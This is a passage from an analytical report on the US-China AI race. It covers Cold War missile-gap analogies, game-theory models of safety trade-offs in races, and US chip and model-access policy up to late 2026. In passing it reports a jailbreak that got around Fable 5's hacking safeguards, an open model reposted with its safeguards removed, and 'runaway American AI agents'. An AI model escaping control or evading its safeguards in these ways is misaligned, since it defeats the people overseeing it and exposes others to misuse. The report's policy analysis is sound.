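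The evidence that programs continue after the original reasons for them are gone is stronger. By the time the truth came out, the programs employed large numbers of people and had powerful supporters, who could usually find another reason to continue. Underestimating a rival also led governments to build more. Truman responded to the unexpected Soviet atomic test of 1949 by approving work on the hydrogen bomb. But historians study these cases because the estimates failed, and accurate estimates that prevented unnecessary weapons would have left much less to write about.

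### How far the cases carry over to AI

People in the AI industry draw on this history. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommends Rhodes's book to his staff, according to Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian summary of an analysis in Foreign Affairs. The investor Marc Andreessen called the release of DeepSeek's R1 model AI's "Sputnik moment", according to 80,000 Hours. The comparison fits better than he may have intended, because Sputnik was a real achievement from which people inferred too much. It showed only that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, not that hundreds more were coming.

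An October 2026 essay in Foreign Policy, which Minval summarized in Russian, compares the AI race to the missile gap. It argues that Washington is again racing because it assumes its rival will otherwise pull ahead, and that it may be making a worse mistake than in 1957. The old estimates got the number of missiles wrong, but the essay argues that Washington is now tracking the wrong thing by measuring how capable the best models are, while Beijing measures how widely people and factories use AI.

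The essay therefore accepts that Chinese models are only a few months behind, rather than claiming that Americans exaggerate their abilities, and lists evidence of their spread. By mid-2025 almost half of Chinese industrial companies had adopted specialized models or AI agents, according to the consultancy IDC, and the government wants 1,000 industrial agents by 2027. In mid-September, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter were Chinese. Developers downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.3 more than 1.4 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and no American rule or emergency switch could recall those copies. Developers also made about 80 modified versions, including one posted within days that had its safeguards removed.

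The argument about safety is the essay's strongest. The essay's adoption figures are weaker evidence of national power, and they carry some of the same risk as the Air Force's factory estimates. According to Minval, nobody outside the Chinese government knows quite what its target of 70% adoption means. The essay also cites the 12,800 humanoid robots that China made last year, about 90% of the world's output. But in October a Chinese state-backed institute warned that the robotics industry was overheating. According to Colville's summary of the institute's report in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, operating a humanoid robot costs 500,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, far more than employing people for most of the jobs it is meant to take. Someone who counted the robots without checking what they did could easily overestimate China's lead.

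In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who say China will win the AI race if America slows down have misjudged Beijing's capabilities. On that view, Washington is overestimating China much as it overestimated the Soviet Union in 1957.

The US Air Force produced some of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and it stood to receive most of the new American ones. American technology companies have similar reasons to emphasize Chinese competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors. A self-interested warning can still be right, as it was in 1949, when the American officials who wanted more bombs were correct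 about the Soviet test.

Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, rejects the comparison with missiles because a country that was behind in missiles could catch up by building more. He quotes Chris Brose, president of Anduril, a defense company that sells AI-driven weapons. Brose argues that AI may improve itself so quickly that a country which falls behind can never recover. None of the four cases tests this argument, since a Minuteman missile could not help design its successor. The record so far gives it little support. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and if being ahead greatly sped up further progress, that gap should have grown much wider by now. The gap could still widen if AI takes over more of the research.

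Others doubt that any lead in AI would be decisive. An article in Lawfare argues that even before computers, weapons spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that AI should spread faster because digital technology is easy to copy. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* adds that AI has no single threshold like the first atomic bomb. The same article rejects the Cold War analogy but still appears to overestimate China, since it puts the American lead at only two to three months, shorter than in nearly all of the year's published measurements.

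The Soviet bomb may be a better guide to China's position as the follower. American officials hope that a shortage of advanced chips will hold China back, much as Groves relied on a shortage of uranium. Soviet scientists got around their shortage, and Chinese labs have partly got around theirs by renting chips abroad and finding more efficient methods. The parallel is limited because advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium ore is to find, but it is still a reason to be careful with forecasts that depend on a single shortage.

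The most obvious objection to these comparisons is that anyone can download and test many of China's best models. American officials could not test Soviet missiles in 1957. American and British testers had results for Kimi K3 within a week, whereas it took four years after Sputnik to settle how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. If secrecy caused the old mistakes, open models should prevent many new ones.

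Qian observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet Americans keep describing China as about to catch up or win. She thinks many are still shocked by R1 and wonder whether the benchmarks miss something or China has a hidden advantage. She considers this largely a psychological problem. Some of the doubt is also rational, because downloading the models a lab has released reveals nothing about the ones it has kept to itself. Satellites, by contrast, could eventually photograph nearly every place where a large missile base might be, so finding only a few bases meant that few existed.

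The downloads may not last either. President Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July to seize the chance to encourage open-source AI, but warned in the same speech about how fast AI was advancing, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. Colville is less pessimistic and thinks the export controls Beijing proposed in October are meant more to monitor releases than to stop them.

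Under that draft, developers would need a license to export a model that has two trillion or more parameters, was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or ranks in the top ten of a major leaderboard. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would have needed a license. Officials have suggested that licenses for open releases would be nearly automatic. But the draft would ban exports of AI that is especially good at writing and running malicious code, unless the technology is already public. If Beijing adopts the draft unchanged, American testers could lose access to the models whose hacking abilities worry them most.

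## Does knowing a rival's capability make a race safer or more dangerous?

Formal models of technology races suggest that knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the two sides learn. A state that finds it is far ahead has room to be careful, and one that finds it is too far behind to catch up may give up. Two states that find they are almost level have the strongest reason to neglect safety. The overall effect depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning and how much each side minds losing.

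The models are small sets of equations about incentives. Nobody seems to have fitted one to data on American and Chinese AI, so their numbers are better for comparing situations than for predicting events.

### When the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus s, and the team with the best performance always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

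A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η (eta) is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. A team doesn't care who wins when η = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when η = 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, so its payoff from overtaking is about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat it gets (1 − η)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s. The follower is indifferent when

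s − Δ = (1 − η)s, which gives s = Δ/η

The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/η, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to the maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles its safety to 0.6. If the teams are exactly level, safety falls to zero.

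To study information, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). A large µ means that differences in capability usually matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting safety. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | η = 1, µ = 2 | η = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
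| Its own capability only | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability is cautious, because it can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race or only make a victory it would have had anyway more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the follower is close, even if both are strong. If capability matters much more than cutting safety in deciding who wins (a large µ), two teams are close to each other more often than they are both weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability.

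Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", but they found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low, as the last column shows. With public knowledge, a leader with a modest lead can then be completely safe, whereas a weak team that knows only its own capability still skimps on safety.

The model's strongest assumption is that the team with even the smallest performance edge always wins the race. Real research involves dead ends and lucky guesses, so a weaker team sometimes wins.

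### When the weaker side can get lucky

Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work on earlier weapons races has already come up, added luck to the model. A state with capability x and safety s has performance k = x − s, and its chance of winning is

P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

Here exp is the exponential function, i and j are the two states, and m is decisiveness, how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows, the result approaches the earlier rule that the best performer always wins. Each state tries to maximize

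sᵢ·P(i wins) + (1 − η)·sⱼ·P(j wins)

The first part is the value of winning safely, and the second is what the state still gets if its rival wins safely.

In this example, two states with equal capability have both chosen a safety level of 0.8, and one is considering cutting its level to 0.6. The last row of the table shows the same choice for a state that knows it leads by 1.0.

| Situation | Chance of winning after the cut | Payoff before | Payoff after |
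|---|---|---|---|
| Level, m = 2, η = 1 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Level, m = 10, η = 1 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Level, m = 10, η = 0.5 | 88% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Ahead by 1.0, m = 10, η = 1 | almost 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Cutting safety raises the state's chance of winning by only ten percentage points when decisiveness is low, which isn't worth the added danger. When decisiveness is high, it raises that chance by 38 points, and the state gains by taking the risk. Lower enmity makes the same cut unattractive, because the state would benefit somewhat if its rival won safely. The state with a large lead would win anyway, so cutting safety only makes its victory more dangerous.

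In the third row, a smaller cut, from 0.8 to 0.7, would raise the payoff from 0.60 to 0.62. Even a moderately hostile state therefore has some reason to start cutting, and its rival then has a reason to respond.

Two equally capable states stop cutting safety when the expected gain from a further cut equals the expected loss. If one state reduces its safety, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs, so the expected gain is mηsε/4. The expected loss is ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway and its AI is now slightly less likely to work. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(mη).

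At m = 2 and η = 1, this gives full safety. At m = 10 and η = 1, safety falls to 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Each state's payoff is then 0.10, compared with 0.40 when both chose safety of 0.8. Each cut in safety made sense for the state that made it, but both end up worse off. Halving the enmity to η = 0.5 raises safety to 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. Public knowledge reduces risk when it reveals a wide gap, since the leader can relax and the follower has little to gain from a reckless attempt. It increases risk when it reveals a narrow gap, but only slightly if decisiveness is low, because even evenly matched states then gain little by cutting safety. When each state knows only its own capability, a weak state keeps taking risks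 because it suspects it is behind but can't tell that its rival is out of reach.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of about 6. At that level, a state level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by reducing its safety by 0.1. The threshold depends on the values they chose for enmity (0.9) and the spread of capabilities (µ = 1.44), so the more useful finding is the general one that the answer can reverse as decisiveness rises. A peer-reviewed version of their paper appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2023.

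Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is hard to quantify and suggest judging it by how confident the participants are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might easily have been wasted. By 1942 scientists could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and the race had become more decisive.

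Decisiveness seems fairly high for the next release, because AI developers know that more compute and better training data usually produce a better model. It seems low for the longer race to superintelligence, since developers don't know what building it would take. If the path becomes clearer, the same disclosure could be helpful in the early years and dangerous near the end. Governments that agreed to share test results now might therefore regret it later, when they had come to rely on the arrangement.

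The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues place one case in each of four boxes.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | South Africa's nuclear program, low risk | The American missile buildup of the 1950s, high risk |
| Public knowledge | The space race, high risk | States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, low risk |

Four chosen cases can illustrate the paper's theory but hardly test it, and some of them don't fit it well. South Africa was far behind the superpowers in nuclear technology, so it is odd to call the gap small. The paper also describes the space race as probably less risky overall than many other technology races.

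They also consider races in which the loser's work is dangerous too, as it would be if both countries were testing AI that might escape control. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it is less cautious. For two evenly matched states with full enmity, giving the winner's and loser's safety equal weight halves the safety they settle on, from 0.2 to 0.1 at m = 10. A rival that cares less about disasters has a similar effect, because the more careful state cuts its own safety in response.

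### Followers who gamble

So far a wider gap has looked safer, but a follower may take more risks because it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies when states use a new technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it skimps on safety to gamble for an advantage. The shared risk then falls if the follower catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

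It is hard to say whether a government should hope to find its rival close behind or far behind. An American official who discovered that Chinese labs were closer than expected might be right to fear a tighter race. But if the Chinese government had been tempted to take risks because it was behind, a smaller gap could make it more cautious. To judge which was more likely, the official would need to know how Beijing viewed the stakes, which benchmark scores don't show.

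Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also warn of "risk compensation", as when drivers go faster because their brakes are better. If neither side is using the most dangerous technology yet, making it somewhat safer may persuade one of them to start, which would cancel some or all of the safety gain.

A bargain might work better than either secrecy or disclosure alone. According to *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can sometimes get a follower to promise not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in return. The follower can resume racing if the leader breaks the deal, which gives the leader a reason to honor it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. It doesn't require perfect monitoring, but both sides would need at least a rough idea of the gap to know whether to try it.

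### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In the models above, a state can adjust safety by degrees. Much of the academic debate concerns a simpler choice between racing and holding back. Whether it helps to know what the rival will do depends on the payoffs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a prisoner's dilemma to describe how supporters of racing see the situation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a trust dilemma describes the situation better. The table gives one state's payoffs in each dilemma. Its rival faces the same choice.

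| Game and own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Perfect intelligence about the rival's plans wouldn't change either state's choice. They could avoid this outcome only by changing the payoffs, perhaps with a treaty that punished cheating.

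In the trust dilemma, a state should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back, so knowledge about the rival can change the outcome. Suppose holding back is worth 10 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races, while racing is worth 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if it races. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability that the rival will hold back is greater than one in nine, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman use this kind of reasoning to argue that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

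That argument depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. Their table values that outcome at 0, one point worse than a mutual race. Someone who feared permanent subjugation might put it at −20. With every other payoff unchanged, the state would then need to be at least 72% confident that its rival would also hold back before doing so itself. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of racing is about how bad this outcome would be.

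Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how one game can turn into the other. In their RAND model, the first country to build AGI gets A, the second gets B, and both pay a cost c if either of them accelerates at the expense of safety. A cautious country has a chance x, less than one half, of beating a country that accelerates. If the rival is being cautious, accelerating pays when

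(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, it equals 1.6. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 1, but mutual caution becomes stable if the shared cost is 2 and each country expects the other to be cautious. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

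Abraham and colleagues assume that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one. In their model, matching a rival that has already accelerated therefore adds no danger, so racing is always the best reply to racing. If two hurried projects are in fact more dangerous than one, as seems likely, the model is too favorable to matching a racing rival.

### The arguments against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of people who want the United States to race, but argue that racing would be self-defeating. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it impose its will on its rivals. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about survival.

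On those assumptions, a rival that saw an American project nearing success would have a reason to attack it. The project's builders might also lose control of a system assumed to be stronger than any army. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as foreign ones, which would threaten American democracy.

The danger remains even when rivals know more about the project. If they can spy on it successfully, they may copy enough to keep pace. If they can see it but can't steal from it, they may decide to stop it by force. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely to solve this because such a project would be too large to hide.

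They also give an example in which knowing more about a rival makes the race safer. Suppose the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it estimates a 20% chance that China will, and considers that outcome just as bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would build. It would not build if an agreement, with some means of checking compliance, could reduce the chance of China building to below 10%. Their conclusion therefore depends on how confident governments can be about each other's actions, as well as on how dangerous superintelligence is.

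Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also grant that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it first would give a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who has that advantage, and that a rival is racing or is likely to race. They argue that a mutual race is worse than its supporters think, because it could bring nuclear instability, misuse or loss of control. A race would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder to stop when tests reveal a problem. They therefore lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1.

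They then question whether coming first would bring a decisive advantage. A rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, and it could catch up by stealing the leader's model weights. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint.

Those changes do less to weaken the case for racing than they may appear to. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are now worth the same. If the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and restraint 0. On these numbers, a state with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race. To make restraint the better choice, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need their further arguments that cooperation brings extra benefits and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. The second argument is plausible, but the table can't capture it because it treats the rival's choice as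 fixed. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a moratorium. It is a preprint from May and has not been peer reviewed. In its model, each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. The most important variable is C, the harm from losing control of superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning safely. Earlier models usually treated a catastrophe as no worse than a complete victory by the rival. This model allows it to be much worse, as human extinction presumably would be.

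If two evenly matched states see the race as winner-takes-all, the formulas imply that, at the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, both race when C is below about 1.6. They face a trust dilemma when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and above 8.9 each does better to pause even if the other races. The uncertainty setting works much like decisiveness in reverse, and the lower setting corresponds to m = 10 in the earlier example. Doubling the uncertainty, equivalent to m = 5, lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a state is easier to persuade to stop when it is less certain that extra speed would win the race.

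In an uneven race, by contrast, a leader that is ahead by 0.3, twice the boost a state gets from racing, pauses whatever the follower does. The follower races if C is below about 3.9, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. A government that stopped because it knew it had a comfortable lead could give its rival a reason to speed up.

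The paper also argues that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. It cites statements by researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded from 2023 onward. This is fair evidence of growing public concern but weak evidence of what presidents and party leaders privately believe. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Dung co-wrote both this paper and *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not fully independent.

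Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain, in line with the 2013 finding, but their model assumes that both states know the gap exactly.

### The case for racing

In both dilemmas, a state should race if it expects its rival to. Supporters of racing can start from this point, and they doubt that anything could lead a state to expect restraint instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes this passage to dispute it. If Aschenbrenner is right about treaties and superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, the future of a state that holds back would depend on its rival's goodwill.

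A stronger argument, drawn from the models themselves, is that racing now could be safer for everyone, including the loser. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a larger lead allows more caution. A state that races while AI is still fairly harmless may build a lead that lets it take more care when the dangerous stage arrives. If it holds back early, it may reach that stage level with its rival, which is the least safe position in the model.

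Supporters add that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and may need AI's help to control still more powerful systems. If so, a slowdown would delay progress on safety as well as the danger. Developing AI sooner could also bring earlier cures for diseases and faster economic growth.

The argument for building a lead depends on three conditions. First, racing has to widen the gap, but the rival can respond by racing harder, stealing weights or distilling models, and the American lead has not grown steadily so far. Second, the leader has to recognize the dangerous stage when it arrives. Third, the leader has to slow down at that point, which is hard to imagine while nobody in Washington can say how large a lead would be enough.

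Officials in Beijing could also argue that they need a lead to have time for safety later. Katzke and Futerman point out that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese planner who took that seriously would have good reason to want China to lead. If both governments race to gain time for safety, neither may ever get it.

The case for racing is strongest if a government is confident that its rival will race regardless, and that a lead is both achievable and worth having. Evidence about the rival's intentions could weaken the first belief, but better measurements of its models probably could not.

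*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States, rather than choosing between racing and restraint, concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however fast it comes. It recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing defenses against AI-enabled military threats. In terms of the models, such defenses should make losing the race less harmful, which would reduce enmity and the pressure to cut corners, even if neither government knew exactly where the other stood.

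### What the models leave out

Private companies build frontier AI, but most of these models of the race have only two players, both states. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. That assumption is clearly too simple for the United States, as Washington's court fight with Anthropic shows.

In the 2013 model, how much care the leader takes depends on its lead over the second-placed team, whichever country that team is in. American companies held the top places on the main general index in August, two points apart. If OpenAI cuts corners because Anthropic is close behind, accurate news about DeepSeek may do little to change that. Adding teams also increases the risk in most versions of the model, and both countries have several teams.

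Domestic politics is also missing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president faces elections every four years and may make choices that hurt the country in the long run. A Chinese leader has rivals and powerful ministries to manage. Either might keep racing even after learning that the other side had stopped, because a company, an agency or a group of voters had come to depend on the race.

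Most of the models also allow only one decision, whereas governments can change course every few months. Abraham and colleagues include a version with repeated decisions, in which two countries stay cautious on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. This can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries do better in the meantime under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. It works less well as AGI gets closer, because there is less time to punish cheating. The threat also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates, so ignorance that might make a race with a single decision safer could undermine cooperation in a repeated one.

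The three information settings are also too simple. In the first, both states know both capabilities; in the second, each knows only its own; in the third, neither knows either one. The United States and China don't fit any of these, since each can test some of the other's models but not the unreleased ones. A state can also be wrong about its rival's capability, as the United States was when it feared a German atomic bomb.

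States cannot lie about their capability in any of these models, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list spying and voluntary disclosure as subjects for later work. The 2013 model still suggests that both sides would have a reason to exaggerate the American lead. The leader would want the gap to seem wide so that the follower gives up. The follower would want the same because a relaxed leader chooses more safety and is easier to overtake.

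Companies have other motives, since they need customers and investors, and a lab that pretended to be weak would lose both. DeepSeek admitted that V4 trailed the best American models, and CAISI's tests put it even further behind. So if DeepSeek was misleading anyone, it was by making itself look stronger, and not, as a suspicious reader of the 2013 model might think, by feigning weakness to make American labs relax.

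## How has fear of the rival changed policy in Washington and Beijing?

Fear of China has shaped American AI policy since late 2024, but in conflicting ways. Officials have cited Chinese competition as a reason to restrict chip sales, to allow them, and to leave American labs largely unregulated. Beijing has moved more consistently toward making its own chips and keeping its researchers and start-ups from coming under American control. Both governments often acted when little evidence about the rival was public, and in several cases little emerged afterward.

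### The American record

| Date | Measure | Trigger | Belief about the rival | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2024 | Commission calls for an AGI "Manhattan Project" | Rapid progress in AI | China is racing to AGI | Little before or since |
| Dec. 2024 | Limits on fast memory for AI chips | Chinese progress in chipmaking | China still depends on foreign parts | Before |
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Concern about Chinese supercomputers, after DeepSeek's R1 | China could build powerful systems with weaker chips | R1 before, a congressional report a week after |
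| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | A presidential order in January | China will win if America regulates too much | Tests of Chinese models mostly after |
| Dec. 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 | Lobbying and a trade truce | Huawei is already close behind | An unpublished assessment |
| April–Sept. 2026 | Memo and advisory on distillation | Complaints from American labs | Chinese labs depend on copying | Company figures before, official details after |
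| June 2026 | Suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models | A reported way around safeguards | Adversaries could use them for hacking | No details before or since |
| Oct. 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Runaway American AI agents | Coming second would be dangerous | Nothing new about China |
| Nov. 2026 | Rule against remote use of advanced chips | Chinese firms' use of chips abroad | Overseas computing keeps Chinese labs competitive | Officials' claims before, technical evidence the same month |

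In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, sign multiyear contracts with AI and data-center companies, and give AI projects the same priority for scarce supplies as the most urgent defense work. The commission offered little evidence that Beijing had a comparable program. The comparison was also unfortunate, because the original Manhattan Project was meant to beat a German bomb effort that had barely begun.

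Congress did not fund the program, but a presidential order repeated the comparison a year later. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) described "a race for global technology dominance" and called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission itself is more modest, since it has the Energy Department build a shared AI platform for scientific research and doesn't aim at AGI.

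DeepSeek's R1 changed the administration's overall approach less than the timing suggests. Trump signed the order that led to the AI Action Plan on January 23, 2025, three days after R1 came out, but the Republican platform had already promised in July 2024 to repeal President Biden's AI rules. R1 gave the administration a better argument for a change it already intended to make. The plan's introduction, as reproduced by Chiang, includes the line "the AI race is America's to win". About two months after the plan, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found that they trailed American ones.

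The administration then cited the race to oppose state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, the White House tried to restrain the states without Congress through an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which said that US leadership in AI would promote national security and "dominance across many domains". Nobody had shown that state laws were helping China catch up, though complying with 50 sets of rules could slow a company down. AI companies also had their own reasons for wanting relief from those laws.

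### Restricting chips, then selling them

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later tightened the rules several times. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. In January 2025 it announced a worldwide licensing system for chips and for the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew that system in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

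Trump's officials were at first stricter about China itself. In April 2025 they told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. They said they were concerned that H20s could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. They reversed course in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

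On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which by one widely cited estimate is nearly six times as powerful as the H20. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The same day, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case that involved H200s.

The decision to allow sales of advanced chips to China is the hardest to explain by fear alone. If officials believed that these chips would help China overtake the United States, they had little reason to allow the sales. Bloomberg reported at the time that the White House had based its decision partly on an assessment that Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. If the assessment was right, keeping the ban would mostly have taken customers from Nvidia and given Huawei a protected market. Supporters of the ban replied that Huawei could not make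 nearly enough chips to meet Chinese demand. The government did not publish its assessment, so outsiders could not check whether it had considered how many chips Huawei could make.

Supporters and opponents of chip controls both used the belief that China was strong to argue their case. They disagreed about how the controls would affect Chinese industry. Supporters expected them to deprive Chinese labs of computing power, while opponents expected them to speed up the growth of Chinese chipmakers. Both effects may be real, with the shortage coming first and the stronger competitors later.

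### The June 2026 access suspension

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which the company had released that week, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The department sent the order in a private letter, so the main public document is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the statement, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

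Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government said a trusted partner had found it, and that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users.

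National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). A company could therefore break the rules by letting a foreign employee use an internal tool that sent requests to Fable in the background.

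LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* described the order as a major escalation of US efforts to hold back foreign adversaries' AI, which until then had focused on chips and chipmaking tools. But the order was poorly suited to the danger, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak and a British bank using Fable to write ordinary software posed little threat. Commerce probably used export controls because they were available and the government had no general power to take a model off the market.

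The government also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, so officials had evidently become nervous about the most capable models in general. Some people may still suspect that the order was part of Washington's fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, supported the order in a post that mentioned "pre-IPO valuation", an apparent dig at Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

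The controls lasted less than three weeks. Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, quotes a letter from Lutnick saying that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither the government nor Anthropic explained what the company had changed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the original danger was serious or whether Anthropic fixed it.

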